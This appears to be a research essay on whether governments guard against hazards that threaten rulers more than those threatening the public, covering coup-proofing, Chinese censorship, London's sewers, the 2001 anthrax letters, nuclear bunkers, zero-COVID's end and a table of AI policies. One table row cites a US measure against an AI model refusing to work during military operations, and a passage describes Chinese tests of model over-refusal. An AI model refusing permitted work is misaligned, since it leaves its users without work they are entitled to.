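*The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge, 2015) traces battlefield performance to how an army promotes officers, trains soldiers, arranges command and manages information. Rulers who fear coups tend to handle all four in ways that waste military power. An analysis from IDA, an American defence research institute, reports that Saddam limited his soldiers' training, partly through neglect and partly because he feared that learning about weapons abroad might weaken their Iraqi nationalism.

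Saddam changed course during the war he had started with Iran in 1980. In March 1987 he met his commanders and senior officials to discuss the possibility of losing. The Republican Guard grew from one brigade at the start of the war to 28, and recruited capable men from well beyond Tikrit. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) uses declassified documents to argue that Iraq fought better in these years because Saddam's view of the threats had changed. After the war he went back to his old practices, and his army did badly in 1991 and 2003.

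Talmadge's study of Iraq under Saddam Hussein is some of the best evidence that rulers put more effort into the hazards most likely to remove them. The ruler and the country stayed the same, but Saddam relaxed his precautions against his own officers when Iran became the greater danger. However, Talmadge presents the study as a way of developing a theory, and one ruler can't confirm it.

Citizens far from the capital may suffer much of the harm from coup-proofing. Powell (2017) notes that many leaders stay in power while parts of their countries remain in civil war, and investigates whether coup-proofing helps explain this. In Mali in 2012, soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré and accused him of denying the army what it needed to fight rebels in the north. Touré rejected the accusation, but if it was true, his coup-proofing helped cause the coup.

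Coup-proofing can also make a government more violent towards its own people. Greitens's 2016 book *Dictators and their Secret Police* describes a *coercive dilemma*. Rival agencies staffed from a favoured group make a coup harder, but detecting popular unrest calls for a unified service that recruits from the whole population. Rival agencies gather poorer intelligence, so they struggle to identify who is organising opposition, and their agents have career incentives to use more force. Greitens told the Weatherhead East Asian Institute that violence fell in Taiwan during the 1950s, when one bureau began to coordinate its security agencies, but rose steadily in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, whose agencies had no common authority.

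Feaver, Brooks and colleagues (2019) discuss weaknesses in Greitens's book. Risa Brooks points out that Egypt's President Hosni Mubarak prevented coups for three decades by striking a bargain with the army, without dividing his security services. Greitens could reply that Mubarak didn't fear a coup, but if that was because the bargain worked, her theory risks being circular. Joseph Wright adds that nearly all her cases are dictatorships that became democracies peacefully, though most dictatorships do not.

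### Censorship and "political security" in China

The posts that censors delete can show what a government fears. In 2011 Chinese websites removed most objectionable posts by hand, usually within 24 hours. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts used an automated system to download posts before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected almost 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 websites and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Overall, censors removed about 13 percent.

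The researchers then looked for sudden surges of discussion. They found 87, traced each to an event, and sorted the events into types. Two people who repeated the sorting independently agreed on 86 of them. One type, events with *collective action potential*, involved protests, people who had organised protests before, or the kind of nationalist feeling that had led to protests. During surges about these events, the share of posts that censors deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During surges about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual.

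Praise or criticism of the government had little effect on whether Chinese censors deleted a post. They removed about 80 percent of posts about the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man whose home the state had demolished. They removed about 10 percent of posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. They deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's treatment of people who lost their homes, but left up one that called a city's officials shameless, greedy and immoral. The censors tried to delete everything about an event that might bring people together, including support for the government, and not just calls to protest.

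These results fit the claim, because crowds, unlike insults alone, can bring down a government. But preventing disorder can also protect the public. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, censors removed a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had started a rush to buy salt. Public safety is a less convincing reason for deleting posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed. Criticism of the censors was also an exception, since they always deleted it at a high rate.

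The study misses the posts that automatic filters blocked and whatever people were too frightened to write. Its categories also overlap, since Ai Weiwei has both criticised the state and organised people. *Dilemma of Criticism* notes a rival finding that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The data predate Xi Jinping taking power in 2012, and his government may censor differently.

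Under Xi, official doctrine puts the party's own safety first. His "comprehensive national security concept" covers the armed forces, the economy, food, energy and much else, but it centres on "political security", which *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress* (Greitens, 2023) describes as essentially regime security. Political security means protecting the socialist system, the party's leadership, and the authority of the Central Committee with Xi at its core. Xi's 2022 report to the party congress calls it the "fundamental task" and gives international security a supporting role. The report also calls for early warning systems, and for local people to report and settle disputes before they spread beyond the village.

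A doctrine shows only where a government directs its attention, and internal security's share of China's budget hardly changed between 2012 and 2022. But the party has accepted some economic cost. In 2023 it widened the legal definition of espionage, and a crackdown on foreign firms, reportedly led by the Ministry of State Security, risked driving away investment. The doctrine is broad enough to cover epidemics too, so the evidence for the claim is the order of its priorities.

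### Assassinations and what followed

On 10 September 1898 an Italian anarchist stabbed Empress Elisabeth of Austria to death in Geneva. Italy called a conference against anarchism, and delegates from 21 countries met in Rome eleven weeks after the killing. They agreed that governments should treat anarchist attacks as ordinary crimes, so that attackers couldn't avoid extradition by claiming a political motive. They also agreed that each country should set up a central office to watch anarchists and exchange information with the others.

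The 1898 Rome conference against anarchism achieved little. Britain refused to sign the final agreement, and few governments turned the resolutions into law. An anarchist killed King Umberto of Italy in 1900, and another shot the American president, William McKinley, in 1901. About ten governments signed a secret agreement on police cooperation in 1904, without Britain, France or the United States. The historian Richard Bach Jensen gives the conference more credit, because police forces did exchange more information afterwards.

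The first Sanitary Conference, by comparison, took 13 years to arrange. But governments could also move quickly on a shared hazard, as when officials called the later conference on plague within months. They had been slower to act against anarchists than the Rome conference suggests, since anarchists had already killed France's president in 1894 and Spain's prime minister in 1897. Both kinds of conference met similar obstacles. At the Rome conference, Britain guarded its tradition of political asylum much as it had protected its shipping at the Sanitary Conferences.

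Assassins killed three American presidents between 1789 and 1901, or about 2.7 percent a year, which is close to the average country's yearly chance of a successful coup since 1950. Congress set up no lasting protection after the murders of Abraham Lincoln in 1865 and James Garfield in 1881. The Secret Service, an agency that pursued counterfeiters, began to guard the president full time, with two agents, only after William McKinley's murder in 1901. Congress made this protection permanent in law in 1951, after gunmen tried to kill Harry Truman, and extended it to presidential candidates in 1968, after the murder of Robert Kennedy. The agency now costs roughly $3 billion a year, part of which pays for investigating financial crime.

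The protection of US presidents grew mainly in response to attacks, as flood defences grow after floods. It developed slowly partly because many Americans thought bodyguards belonged to kings, and some presidents disliked having them. Another reason was that a president's death did not bring down the regime. The vice president took over and Congress carried on as before, so the members of Congress who controlled funding were in little danger themselves.

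### Rulers who misjudged the danger

Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi of Iran had guarded carefully against coups. His commanders reported to him separately and had little practice acting together. Protests began in Qom in January 1978 and spread as mourners gathered after each new round of deaths. In the autumn, strikes crippled the oil industry. The Shah left in January 1979, and his army declared itself neutral the next month.

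In August 1978 the CIA still judged that Iran was not even close to revolution. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who reviewed the agency's work, found that analysts expected the Shah to crack down hard if the danger became serious. Because he hadn't, they concluded that it wasn't serious, and nothing could correct this belief until it was too late. The Shah alternated between force and concessions while hiding his cancer. His precautions against plots had also left the army poorly prepared to handle crowds, an example of Greitens's dilemma.

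East Germany's government watched closely for threats to its power. By Greitens's count, the Stasi had one officer for every 166 people, and one officer or informant for every 67, compared with one officer for every 5,090 in Saddam's Iraq. In August 1989 the Stasi's minister, Erich Mielke, asked his officers whether an uprising like that of 1953 was about to break out, and one assured him that it wasn't. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces didn't shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

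The economist Timur Kuran explains the surprise in *Now Out of Never* (1991) by *preference falsification*, which means hiding what one really wants because honesty is dangerous. He supposes that each person will protest only once a certain share of the population is already protesting. In a society of ten people, these thresholds might be

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent.

The first person protests alone, which brings the share to 10 percent, too low for anyone else to join. If the second person becomes slightly angrier and their threshold falls to 10 percent, they join too. That brings the share to 20 percent, so the third person joins, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. A secret police force that interviewed everybody the day before would have found almost no change in their views.

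In a survey a few months after the Wall opened, only 5 percent of East Germans said they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, while 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. This supports Kuran's theory, but hidden preferences are only part of the explanation. The Stasi had reported growing discontent, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that his troops wouldn't rescue the government. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can observe the thresholds in advance.

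German conservatives in 1933 had much less excuse, because Hitler had never hidden his contempt for democracy. His party had won a third of the vote in November 1932, down from 37 percent in July, so he seemed useful and slightly weakened. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor on 30 January, with only two other Nazis in the cabinet. Papen boasted that within two months they would have Hitler in a corner. But one of those two Nazis, Hermann Göring, took control of the police in Prussia, the largest German state. By July the Nazis were the only legal party, and in June 1934 they murdered two of Papen's closest aides.

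### Why rulers make these mistakes

The resources that make an ally useful to a ruler also make the ally dangerous. Hitler could bring the conservatives millions of voters and help against the Communists, whom they feared more than him. President Erdoğan's government blames the attempted coup of 2016 on followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen. An essay in Jadaliyya points out that Gülen's network originally entered Turkey's army, police and courts with the blessing of Erdoğan and his party. A ruler fighting a common enemy sees how helpful an ally is and may not ask what will happen once that enemy is beaten.

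Subordinates need much the same power to protect a ruler as to remove him. A guard commander, for example, needs troops near the palace. An ambitious officer has good reason to seem loyal until he is ready to act. President Salvador Allende of Chile thought Augusto Pinochet was loyal and made him head of the army in August 1973, less than three weeks before Pinochet overthrew him.

Better screening has limited value when plotters are rare, because most of the officers it accuses may be loyal. Suppose that 2 of a ruler's 100 senior officers are plotting, and that the secret police catch 80 percent of plotters but also wrongly accuse 10 percent of loyal officers. On average they will accuse 1.6 plotters and 9.8 loyal officers. A ruler who dismisses everyone accused loses about six loyal officers for each plotter, and still misses one plotter in five. The purge may also give loyal officers a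 reason to plot, so a ruler could sensibly ignore such accusations, even at the risk of falling to a coup.

Fear makes popular movements even harder to judge. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can trust their expressions of support, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the *dictator's dilemma*. King and colleagues suggest that China's leaders may tolerate online criticism partly to learn what people think. If so, they give up some control over speech in exchange for earlier warning of unrest.

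The Shah, Mielke and Allende all had strong reasons to protect their positions, but they misjudged the danger. A strong motive to act early doesn't guarantee that a ruler will recognise a threat in time.

### Plots that left no record

Secret police who stop a plot before anyone acts may leave historians no evidence of it. Greitens argues that many studies of repression have this problem because they start with public protests, which occur only after the secret police have failed to prevent them. Suppose a government stops 40 plots and announces 5 of them, while another 5 plots lead to open coup attempts. A historian would know of 10 plots and find that half had led to open attempts. The true share would be 5 out of 45, or about 11 percent.

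Invented plots make security services look busier and more successful than they are. The absence of coups is also hard to interpret. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* points out that neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they went to war in 1991. American soldiers accepted that they should stay out of politics, while Saddam had purged every officer who might have been able to replace him.

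Case histories are a poor guide to how often coup-proofing works, but they are better evidence of what rulers will give up for it. Historians can document where Syria sent its new tanks in 1973, for example, whether or not anyone was plotting against Asad. Researchers have learned more about plots and suspects from the files of the Stasi and Iraq's Baath Party. Such files usually become available only after a regime has fallen, so researchers learn most about security services that eventually failed.

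## Shared hazards that reached the rulers themselves

Coups and epidemics differ in many ways besides the danger they pose to a ruler, so a government that guards against coups but neglects epidemics might be responding to any of those other differences. We can rule out many of them by following one hazard over time and seeing what a government does once it reaches the people in power.

The comparison also has to allow for other changes over time. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on a hazard and raises this to $300 million after the hazard reaches its leaders. Over the same years, it raises spending on a similar hazard that hasn't reached them from $100 million to $180 million. Whatever caused the second increase, such as public worry, probably also caused $80 million of the first. Self-interest might explain the remaining $120 million. We can rarely find such a close match,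 so for each case we have to ask what else happened at the same time.

A hazard can make rulers uncomfortable or endanger their lives without threatening their hold on power, which is what the claim is about. Of the four cases below, only the one in China in 2022 involved a domestic threat to the rulers' power.

### The Great Stink

Cholera killed about 6,500 Londoners in 1832, 14,000 in 1848–49 and 10,700 in 1853–54. Many doctors blamed foul air, so officials had household waste flushed out of cesspools and into sewers that emptied into the Thames. This made cholera worse because some Londoners still drank from the river. In 1855 Parliament created a Metropolitan Board of Works to build better sewers, but the board could tax property for only a year at a time, so lenders would advance it little money.

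In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames stank. Parliament had recently moved into a new building on its bank. Staff soaked the curtains in chloride of lime to mask the smell, according to the Museum of London's *How Bazalgette built London’s first super sewer*. Historic England's *The Great Stink* mentions discussion of moving Parliament elsewhere. On 15 July Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, introduced a bill to pay for new sewers, which became law 18 days later.

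Under his plan, as reported in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Londoners would pay a property tax of threepence in the pound for forty years, which would raise about £140,000 a year. The Treasury would guarantee loans of up to £3 million, and the Board would no longer need a minister's approval for its designs. The tax came to a little over a shilling a year for each of the city's 2.5 million people. The three epidemics had killed an average of about 1,400 people a year between 1832 and 1854. If sewers had prevented half of those deaths, each life saved would have cost about £200, or roughly five years' wages for a labourer. By the test Δp × L > C, Parliament had probably been neglecting the problem for decades.

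But the Board had been drawing up the engineering plans since 1856, before the stench. Sir Benjamin Hall, the minister responsible at the time, told the Commons that he had sent back two of them because they put the outfall, where the sewage would enter the river, closer to London than the law of 1855 allowed. Moving it further away would have cost much more, and Hall and the Board were still arguing when his government fell for unrelated reasons in February 1858. That July, The Spectator's *The Thames* complained that the new ministers were adopting the measures Hall had rejected. A new government might have settled the dispute without the stench, though perhaps not so fast. Habitats & Heritage's *The Great Stink* points out that Parliament was about to rise until February, so ministers had to act at once or wait six months.

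The smell was worse for everyone in London in 1858, so it might have moved politicians even if they had been sitting in Oxford. But their own discomfort probably mattered, because Parliament passed a financing law in three weeks, which it had not done after 14,000 deaths in 1848–49. Hansard records that when the bill reached the Lords, its sponsor cited the peers' own experience of the river to show that the bill was urgent. Londoners were also to pay for everything, and one MP feared that the bill would pass for that reason alone.

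Because of this haste, the Board built its northern outfall at Barking, east of the city, while a committee was still hearing evidence that sewage released there would float back on the tide. The outfall solved the problem at Westminster, but the Board released the sewage untreated, which left the river foul downstream. In 1878 the pleasure steamer *Princess Alice* sank near the outfalls and about 650 people died. Survivors thought the filthy water had killed some of the victims. The authorities began treating the sewage only in the late 1880s.

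### Anthrax in the Senate's mail

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and to two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. An aide opened Daschle's letter on 15 October. The letters made 22 people ill and killed five of them, none of whom worked for Congress.

Officials protected the Senate first. They quickly tested its staff and gave them antibiotics, but the Washington sorting centre that had handled the letter stayed open until 21 October, and two of its workers died. Health officials had believed that spores couldn't escape from a sealed envelope, so the delay doesn't prove that they valued postal workers less. Since then, the Postal Service has irradiated letters to Congress and the White House, but not ordinary mail.

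Spending on civilian biodefence then rose at least fivefold from its fiscal 2001 level of well under $1 billion, which Congress had set before the attacks. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) counts $24.4 billion for fiscal 2001 to 2005 combined, and between $5.5 billion and $8.2 billion in each year from 2006 to 2014. The rise began almost immediately. *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (Fauci, 2002) describes a proposal to give the government's infectious disease institute an extra $1.5 billion in a single year, the largest increase any of the National Institutes of Health had received up to then.

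The attacks of 11 September may also explain the growth in biodefence spending, since the first anthrax letters went out only a week later. Total federal spending on homeland security roughly doubled between 2001 and 2003, but biodefence spending grew much faster, so the letters probably added something. However, they also showed that somebody could use anthrax as a weapon, which would have alarmed Congress even if every letter had gone to a newspaper.

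Earlier attacks that did not affect American politicians give some idea of how much the Senate letters added. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Congress did very little in response, though nobody had died and investigators took about a year to establish that the poisoning was deliberate. In 1995 a Japanese sect released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The next year Congress passed a law to prepare American cities for such attacks. By the time the letters arrived, several federal agencies already had programmes against bioterrorism, which GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2001) had just reviewed. Vivid attacks abroad had therefore increased protection before any senator was in danger, though by far less than the letters did.

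The best evidence against the self-interest explanation is that Congress paid for protection against pandemic influenza, a natural hazard that had not reached its own offices. In November 2005 President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress provided about $6 billion. The H5N1 bird flu that worried him had not infected any Americans. The money was additional to the biodefence spending counted by Sell and Watson, whose totals exclude funds solely for pandemic flu, and it was about as large as a full year of that spending.

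### Bunkers and shelters

Nuclear war threatened both leaders and citizens from the start, so we can't compare how governments acted before and after it reached the rulers. We can instead compare what they spent on protecting each group. Continuity of government covers the plans, bunkers and succession rules that keep a government working through an attack, while civil defence protects the public, mainly with shelters, warnings and evacuation.

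American civil defence never had much money. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history written for the federal emergency agency, shows that officials asked for $600 million in 1953 and got $43 million. Appropriations peaked at $207.6 million in fiscal 1962, after President Kennedy pressed for fallout shelters. By 1980 they were about $100 million, slightly less after inflation than the programme's first budget in 1951. Congress never paid to build public shelters.

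The "Doomsday Project" was an $8 billion effort to keep leaders in command through six months of nuclear war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Doomsday Project’ Reportedly Scrapped*, which relies on reporting by the *New York Times*. It ran for 11 years until 1994.

| Programme | Spending | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US federal civil defence, 1951–1980 | About $2.5 billion | Protecting the public |
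| US "Doomsday Project", 1983–1994 | $8 billion | Keeping military and civilian leaders in command |
| British Home Office civil defence, 1974–75 | £6.4 million in the year | Civil defence generally |
| Pindar bunker, London, authorised in 1983 | £126 million | Sheltering up to 500 people |

After inflation, the $8 billion is worth almost as much as the government spent on civil defence in the previous thirty years.

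Britain made a similar choice when money was short. In 1968 it disbanded its civil defence volunteers but kept the buildings from which officials would have governed after an attack, a minister confirmed (Hansard, 1968). Home Office spending on civil defence fell from about £10 million in 1960–61 to £4.8 million in 1970–71 (Hansard, 1976). The government kept a large bunker in Wiltshire ready for its own use until 2004, according to Defence Equipment & Support's *Corsham Tunnels*. It also built the Pindar bunker under the Ministry of Defence in London. Statewatch's *126 million Whitehall bunker* reports that Pindar's cost tripled as its capacity grew from about 50 people to 500.

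The Pindar bunker cost about £250,000 per place. Protecting every British citizen to that standard would have cost around £14 trillion, so even a government that cared equally about everyone would have built bunkers only for a few. A better test of its priorities is whether it turned down cheaper protection for the rest. In 1979 Bardyl Tirana, who directed American civil defence, estimated that thirty years of work might add six to eight million survivors in a large nuclear war. The work had cost $2.5 billion in total, or about $360 per person saved if the war happened. Even if the chance of war was only 1 percent, the cost was about $36,000 per expected life saved. More civil defence would have been a bargain if further spending had achieved roughly similar results.

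It might not have. Tirana had an agency to defend, and the cheapest measures presumably came first. CIA's *(Sanitized) Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* (2007), an American government review from the late 1970s, adds that an attacker could respond to shelters by changing targets or using more weapons. It also reports that some officials feared civil defence would tempt leaders to take greater risks by persuading them that a nuclear war was survivable.

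Bunkers also had a public purpose. The Doomsday Project was meant to preserve control of nuclear weapons after an attack. If that convinced the Soviet Union that it could not win by killing the president, it protected everyone by making war less likely. President Eisenhower expected surviving officials to run soup kitchens for a "completely bewildered population", according to Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*. Congress had its own bunker, under a hotel in West Virginia, but only a few members knew about it, so it does little to explain why the rest voted against public shelters.

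American leaders had not made themselves safe either. The late-1970s review estimated that less than 40 percent of them would escape a massive attack uninjured, while 35 to 65 percent of the population would initially survive. These figures aren't directly comparable, because many survivors would be injured, but they don't suggest that leaders had much of an advantage. The federal government spent a total of about $140 million a year on protecting leaders and the public, and it had few hardened shelters.

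The same review estimated that copying the Soviet programme would cost the United States about $2 billion a year. The Soviet Union planned to shelter its leaders and some essential workers in place and to evacuate much of the urban population. This order of priority fits the claim, but the total spending does not fit it well, because the Soviet dictatorship was spending far more on civil defence than the democratic United States. Soviet military doctrine explains this better than accountability does, since Soviet planners wanted enough people and industry to survive for the country to keep fighting and recover.

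Some democracies protected nearly everybody. Switzerland required shelters in new buildings from the 1960s and eventually had a place for every resident. As a neutral country, it could expect fallout from attacks on its neighbours more than direct hits, so shelters would have worked better there. But its example shows that a government could shelter the public as well as its officials.

### The end of zero-COVID

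From 2020 China tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing, lockdowns and compulsory quarantine. By 2022 many people feared the controls more than the virus. Shanghai's residents complained bitterly during a two-month lockdown that spring, but the policy continued. In November, a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, which had been under lockdown for months, and many people believed the controls had trapped the victims. On 27 and 28 November tens of thousands protested in major cities and on some 75 university campuses, according to Asia Times' *How China fell into its zero-Covid trap* (2022). Some protesters in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

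China's government abandoned its zero-COVID policy ten days after the protests began to peak. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from ‘zero-COVID’* describes the "10 Measures" of 7 December, which banned lockdowns and let infected people isolate at home.

There is some direct evidence that the protests mattered. The South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* reports that Xi privately acknowledged the students' frustration and described a new Omicron subvariant as more "flu-like". It also quotes Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, as saying that the protests made the leadership move faster. In Urumqi, the city's party secretary promised to end the lockdown in low-risk areas when faced with a crowd trying to storm the government building, according to The Diplomat (2023). State media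 didn't credit the protesters, as Huang points out in *Did China’s Street Protests End Harsh COVID Policies*, but a government that fears protest would have reason not to publicize that it worked.

But the policy was already in trouble. On 11 November, two weeks before the protests spread, China had shortened quarantine and replaced citywide lockdowns with smaller ones. Chatham House's *China’s zero-COVID cannot continue, reopening is needed* (2022) took these "20 Measures" as a sign that reopening was near. Local governments were running out of money for tests and guards, and some guards were protesting over unpaid wages. The political scientist Patricia Thornton also points to slow growth, youth unemployment and a collapsing property market.

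Omicron may have left the government little choice. South China Morning Post's *How Omicron variant coronavirus led bursting China’s zero-Covid dykes* argues that the virus had simply become too infectious for the controls. Figures for Beijing support this. *January 23* cites a projection that about 76 percent of the city's people, or 16.5 million, had caught the virus by 22 December. Even if infections had doubled every two days after the policy ended on 7 December, the number already infected on that day would have been about

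16.5 million / 2<sup>7.5</sup> ≈ 91,000.

The rate of spread is uncertain, and faster doubling would lower this figure. Still, an outbreak of that size would have been very hard to trace and isolate.

Other evidence suggests that the leadership had not planned to end zero-COVID in December. Chicago Policy Review's *How China's Zero-Covid Policy Evolved and Failed* notes that officials had insisted the November measures were not a loosening. The country was still building quarantine centres just before the protests, according to Global Voices' *China faces a rough road ahead for ending its zero-COVID policies* (2022). The government had also not prepared for a large wave of infections. China Leadership Monitor blames this on the October party congress, which leaders wanted to go smoothly. Another reading, in The Diplomat's *China Exploiting the White Paper Protests to Revoke the Zero COVID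 Policy* (2023), is that Xi wanted to change course for economic reasons and the protests gave him an excuse in case many people died.

Most plausibly, Omicron and the cost of controls would have ended zero-COVID within months, and the protests brought the end forward, though it is unclear whether by days or by months. If the government acted partly to protect its own power, that did not protect the public from the virus. With a few more months, the government could have vaccinated more elderly people and stocked hospitals before a wave that, by the estimate cited earlier, caused 1.87 million excess deaths. The protesters did get relief from the lockdowns, which were also harmful. Rulers who respond to a crowd deal first with what the crowd is angry about, which may not be the greatest danger it faces.

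### How protection spread to the public

The London sewers protected ordinary people because nobody could build them for Parliament alone. A main sewer running through the city carried away everyone's waste. Cholera returned in 1866 and killed about 5,600 Londoners, mostly in the east, where the new system was unfinished and a company had supplied unfiltered water. A bunker, by contrast, protects only the people who have a place in it.

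Biodefence falls in between. Sell and Watson calculate that 88 percent of the 2014 budget went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as basic research on infectious diseases and preparing hospitals for emergencies. Their definition is generous, since it includes any programme with one major part concerning biodefence, and the government might have funded some of this work anyway.

Some of the money later helped fight natural outbreaks. After 2001 the government paid to develop a safer smallpox vaccine in case terrorists released the virus. It also protects against mpox, a related disease, and Americans received more than a million doses during the 2022 outbreak. In 2013 the Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna, then a young company, up to $25 million to develop mRNA medicines against new diseases and engineered weapons. Moderna used mRNA in its COVID-19 vaccine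 seven years later.

But the letters also shaped what the government bought. Early in 2002, the health department planned to spend $1 billion on smallpox vaccine and $135 million on preparing hospitals, according to KFF Health News' *Bush Budget Includes $6B for Bioterror Defense in 2003*. The hospitals' association said hospitals needed about $11 billion. For much of the 2010s, the *New York Times* found, the national medical stockpile spent nearly half its budget on anthrax vaccine. The stockpile had sent out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never replaced most of them, so it had far too few when COVID-19 arrived. It had also let millions of doses of smallpox vaccine expire before mpox spread.

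The parts most useful against ordinary epidemics were also the first to shrink. The 2014 budget proposed 30 percent less for state and local preparedness than in 2002, and 46 percent less for hospitals than in 2006. The money that Congress first spent on a threat to itself did protect the public, but less than it would have if epidemics had been the main concern.

### How much four cases can prove

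All four cases are here because a hazard reached the rulers and something notable followed. That makes them weak evidence for a general rule, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a strong response is 80 percent likely if self-interest drives rulers and 60 percent likely if only the rival explanations are true. Four independent cases with strong responses would then favour self-interest by

(0.8 / 0.6)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 3.2 to 1.

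Someone who began with even odds would end up about 76 percent confident. But if the researcher picks only cases with a strong response, a response is certain to appear under either explanation, and the ratio falls to 1 to 1. Only the details within each case could then help distinguish the two explanations, such as the timing of the London law or the order in which officials protected people from anthrax.

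Several leaders caught COVID-19 during the pandemic, but their approach to it changed little. Boris Johnson spent three nights in intensive care in April 2020, yet he resisted a second lockdown in England that autumn until infections were rising fast. Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil caught the virus in July and kept playing it down. In October, Donald Trump left hospital after three days and told Americans not to be afraid of it. All three had excellent medical care, and recovery may have made the danger seem smaller. They also had political reasons to keep businesses open, because restrictions seemed to threaten their popularity.

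Studies that start with rulers' exposure rather than their response avoid this problem. Quiroz Flores, for example, found that countries with capitals near the coast installed more sea-level stations, which is consistent with the London and anthrax cases. But coastal capitals may also have more ports and people to protect, which could explain the difference. The four cases and the coastal evidence make it likely that exposure sometimes speeds up protection, especially when a workable plan already exists. They cannot show how often this happens, or that a hazard must reach rulers before they will act.

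## What governments have done about AI

AI could threaten a government's hold on power, its standing relative to other states, its whole population or individual users. The table sorts 16 government measures by which of these dangers they address.

*Own authority* means harm to the political system, to the people in office, or to officials' control of the government's own work. *Rivalry* means losing ground to another state, *shared harm* means death or damage on a large scale, and *ordinary harm* means harm to individual consumers and workers. A measure's class depends on the harm that triggers its strictest duty or, if it sets no duties, on the most serious harm in its text. A dash means there is no separate public figure for money or staff.

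| Class | Measure and date | Hazard in the text | Who is protected | Binding? | Money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own authority | China's generative AI rules, August 2023 | Subversion and separatism, then discrimination, false information and loss of privacy | The political system and users | Yes | – |
| Own authority | Safety standard under those rules, February 2024 | 31 risks, starting with subversion | The political system and users | In practice | Companies pay for tests |
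| Own authority | US order on ideological bias in government AI, July 2025 | Slanted or inaccurate answers | Federal agencies and people who rely on them | Yes, for agencies and suppliers | – |
| Own authority | US designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, March 2026 | A model that refuses to work during operations | The armed forces | Yes, for contractors | – |
| Rivalry | US chip export controls, October 2022, extended November 2026 | Chinese military use of advanced chips | The United States and its allies | Yes | About $191 million in 2024 for all export controls |
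| Rivalry | US Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Losing the American lead in AI | The United States | Sets no duties | Led by officials with other jobs |
| Shared harm | EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | People in the EU | Yes | AI Office, over 125 staff for all its work |
| Shared harm | China's AI safety framework, September 2024, revised 2025 | Many risks, including loss of control | The public | No | – |
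| Shared harm | California's frontier AI law, January 2026 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident | The public | Yes | – |
| Shared harm | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models | The public | Yes | New office in the state's financial regulator |
| Shared harm | Illinois safety audits, 2026 | Safety failures in AI models | The public | Yes | Companies pay for audits |
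| Shared harm | White House accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems | The public and other companies | No | Companies pay for controls and audits |
| Shared harm | US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | AI risks and incidents | Both countries | No | – |
| Shared harm | UK AI Security Institute, November 2023 | Misuse of AI and loss of control | The public | No | £66 million a year |
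| Ordinary harm | China's rules on human-like AI services, July 2026 | Emotional dependence and self-harm | Users, especially children | Yes | – |
| Ordinary harm | Illinois law on AI in employment, January 2026 | Discrimination in hiring and firing | Workers | Yes | – |

These are prominent measures, not a random sample, so the number in each class means little. Comparing which measures are binding is more informative. The US federal government and the Chinese government have made the measures that protect their own authority compulsory, at least in practice, and the chip controls are compulsory too. All of their measures against shared harm are voluntary. The binding rules on shared harm come from the European Union and US states.

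This pattern fits the claim, but it also fits other explanations. The four compulsory measures from Washington and Beijing that address authority needed no new legislation, and neither did the chip controls, so officials may have acted where they already had the power. That can't be the whole explanation in the United States. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under an existing law, the Defense Production Act, that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

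### Two measures that are hard to sort

China's 2023 rules ban AI services from generating content that incites subversion or separatism. They also ban discrimination and protect users' privacy and intellectual property. The rules belong under "own authority" because the services that need a security assessment are those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. King and colleagues found that the posts China's censors deleted a decade earlier reflected the same concern with mobilisation.

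The safety standard published under these rules is more mixed. It lists 31 risks, of which 8 are violations of "core socialist values", 9 are forms of discrimination, and the other 14 are mostly commercial and personal harms. A company must prepare at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the rest. The minimum is therefore 400 questions on political and other forbidden content, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. Classified by the number of test questions, the standard would count as a measure against ordinary harm.

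The standard also tests whether models refuse too much. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a separate set it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system. The government seems to want models to give approved answers about politics rather than avoid the subject.

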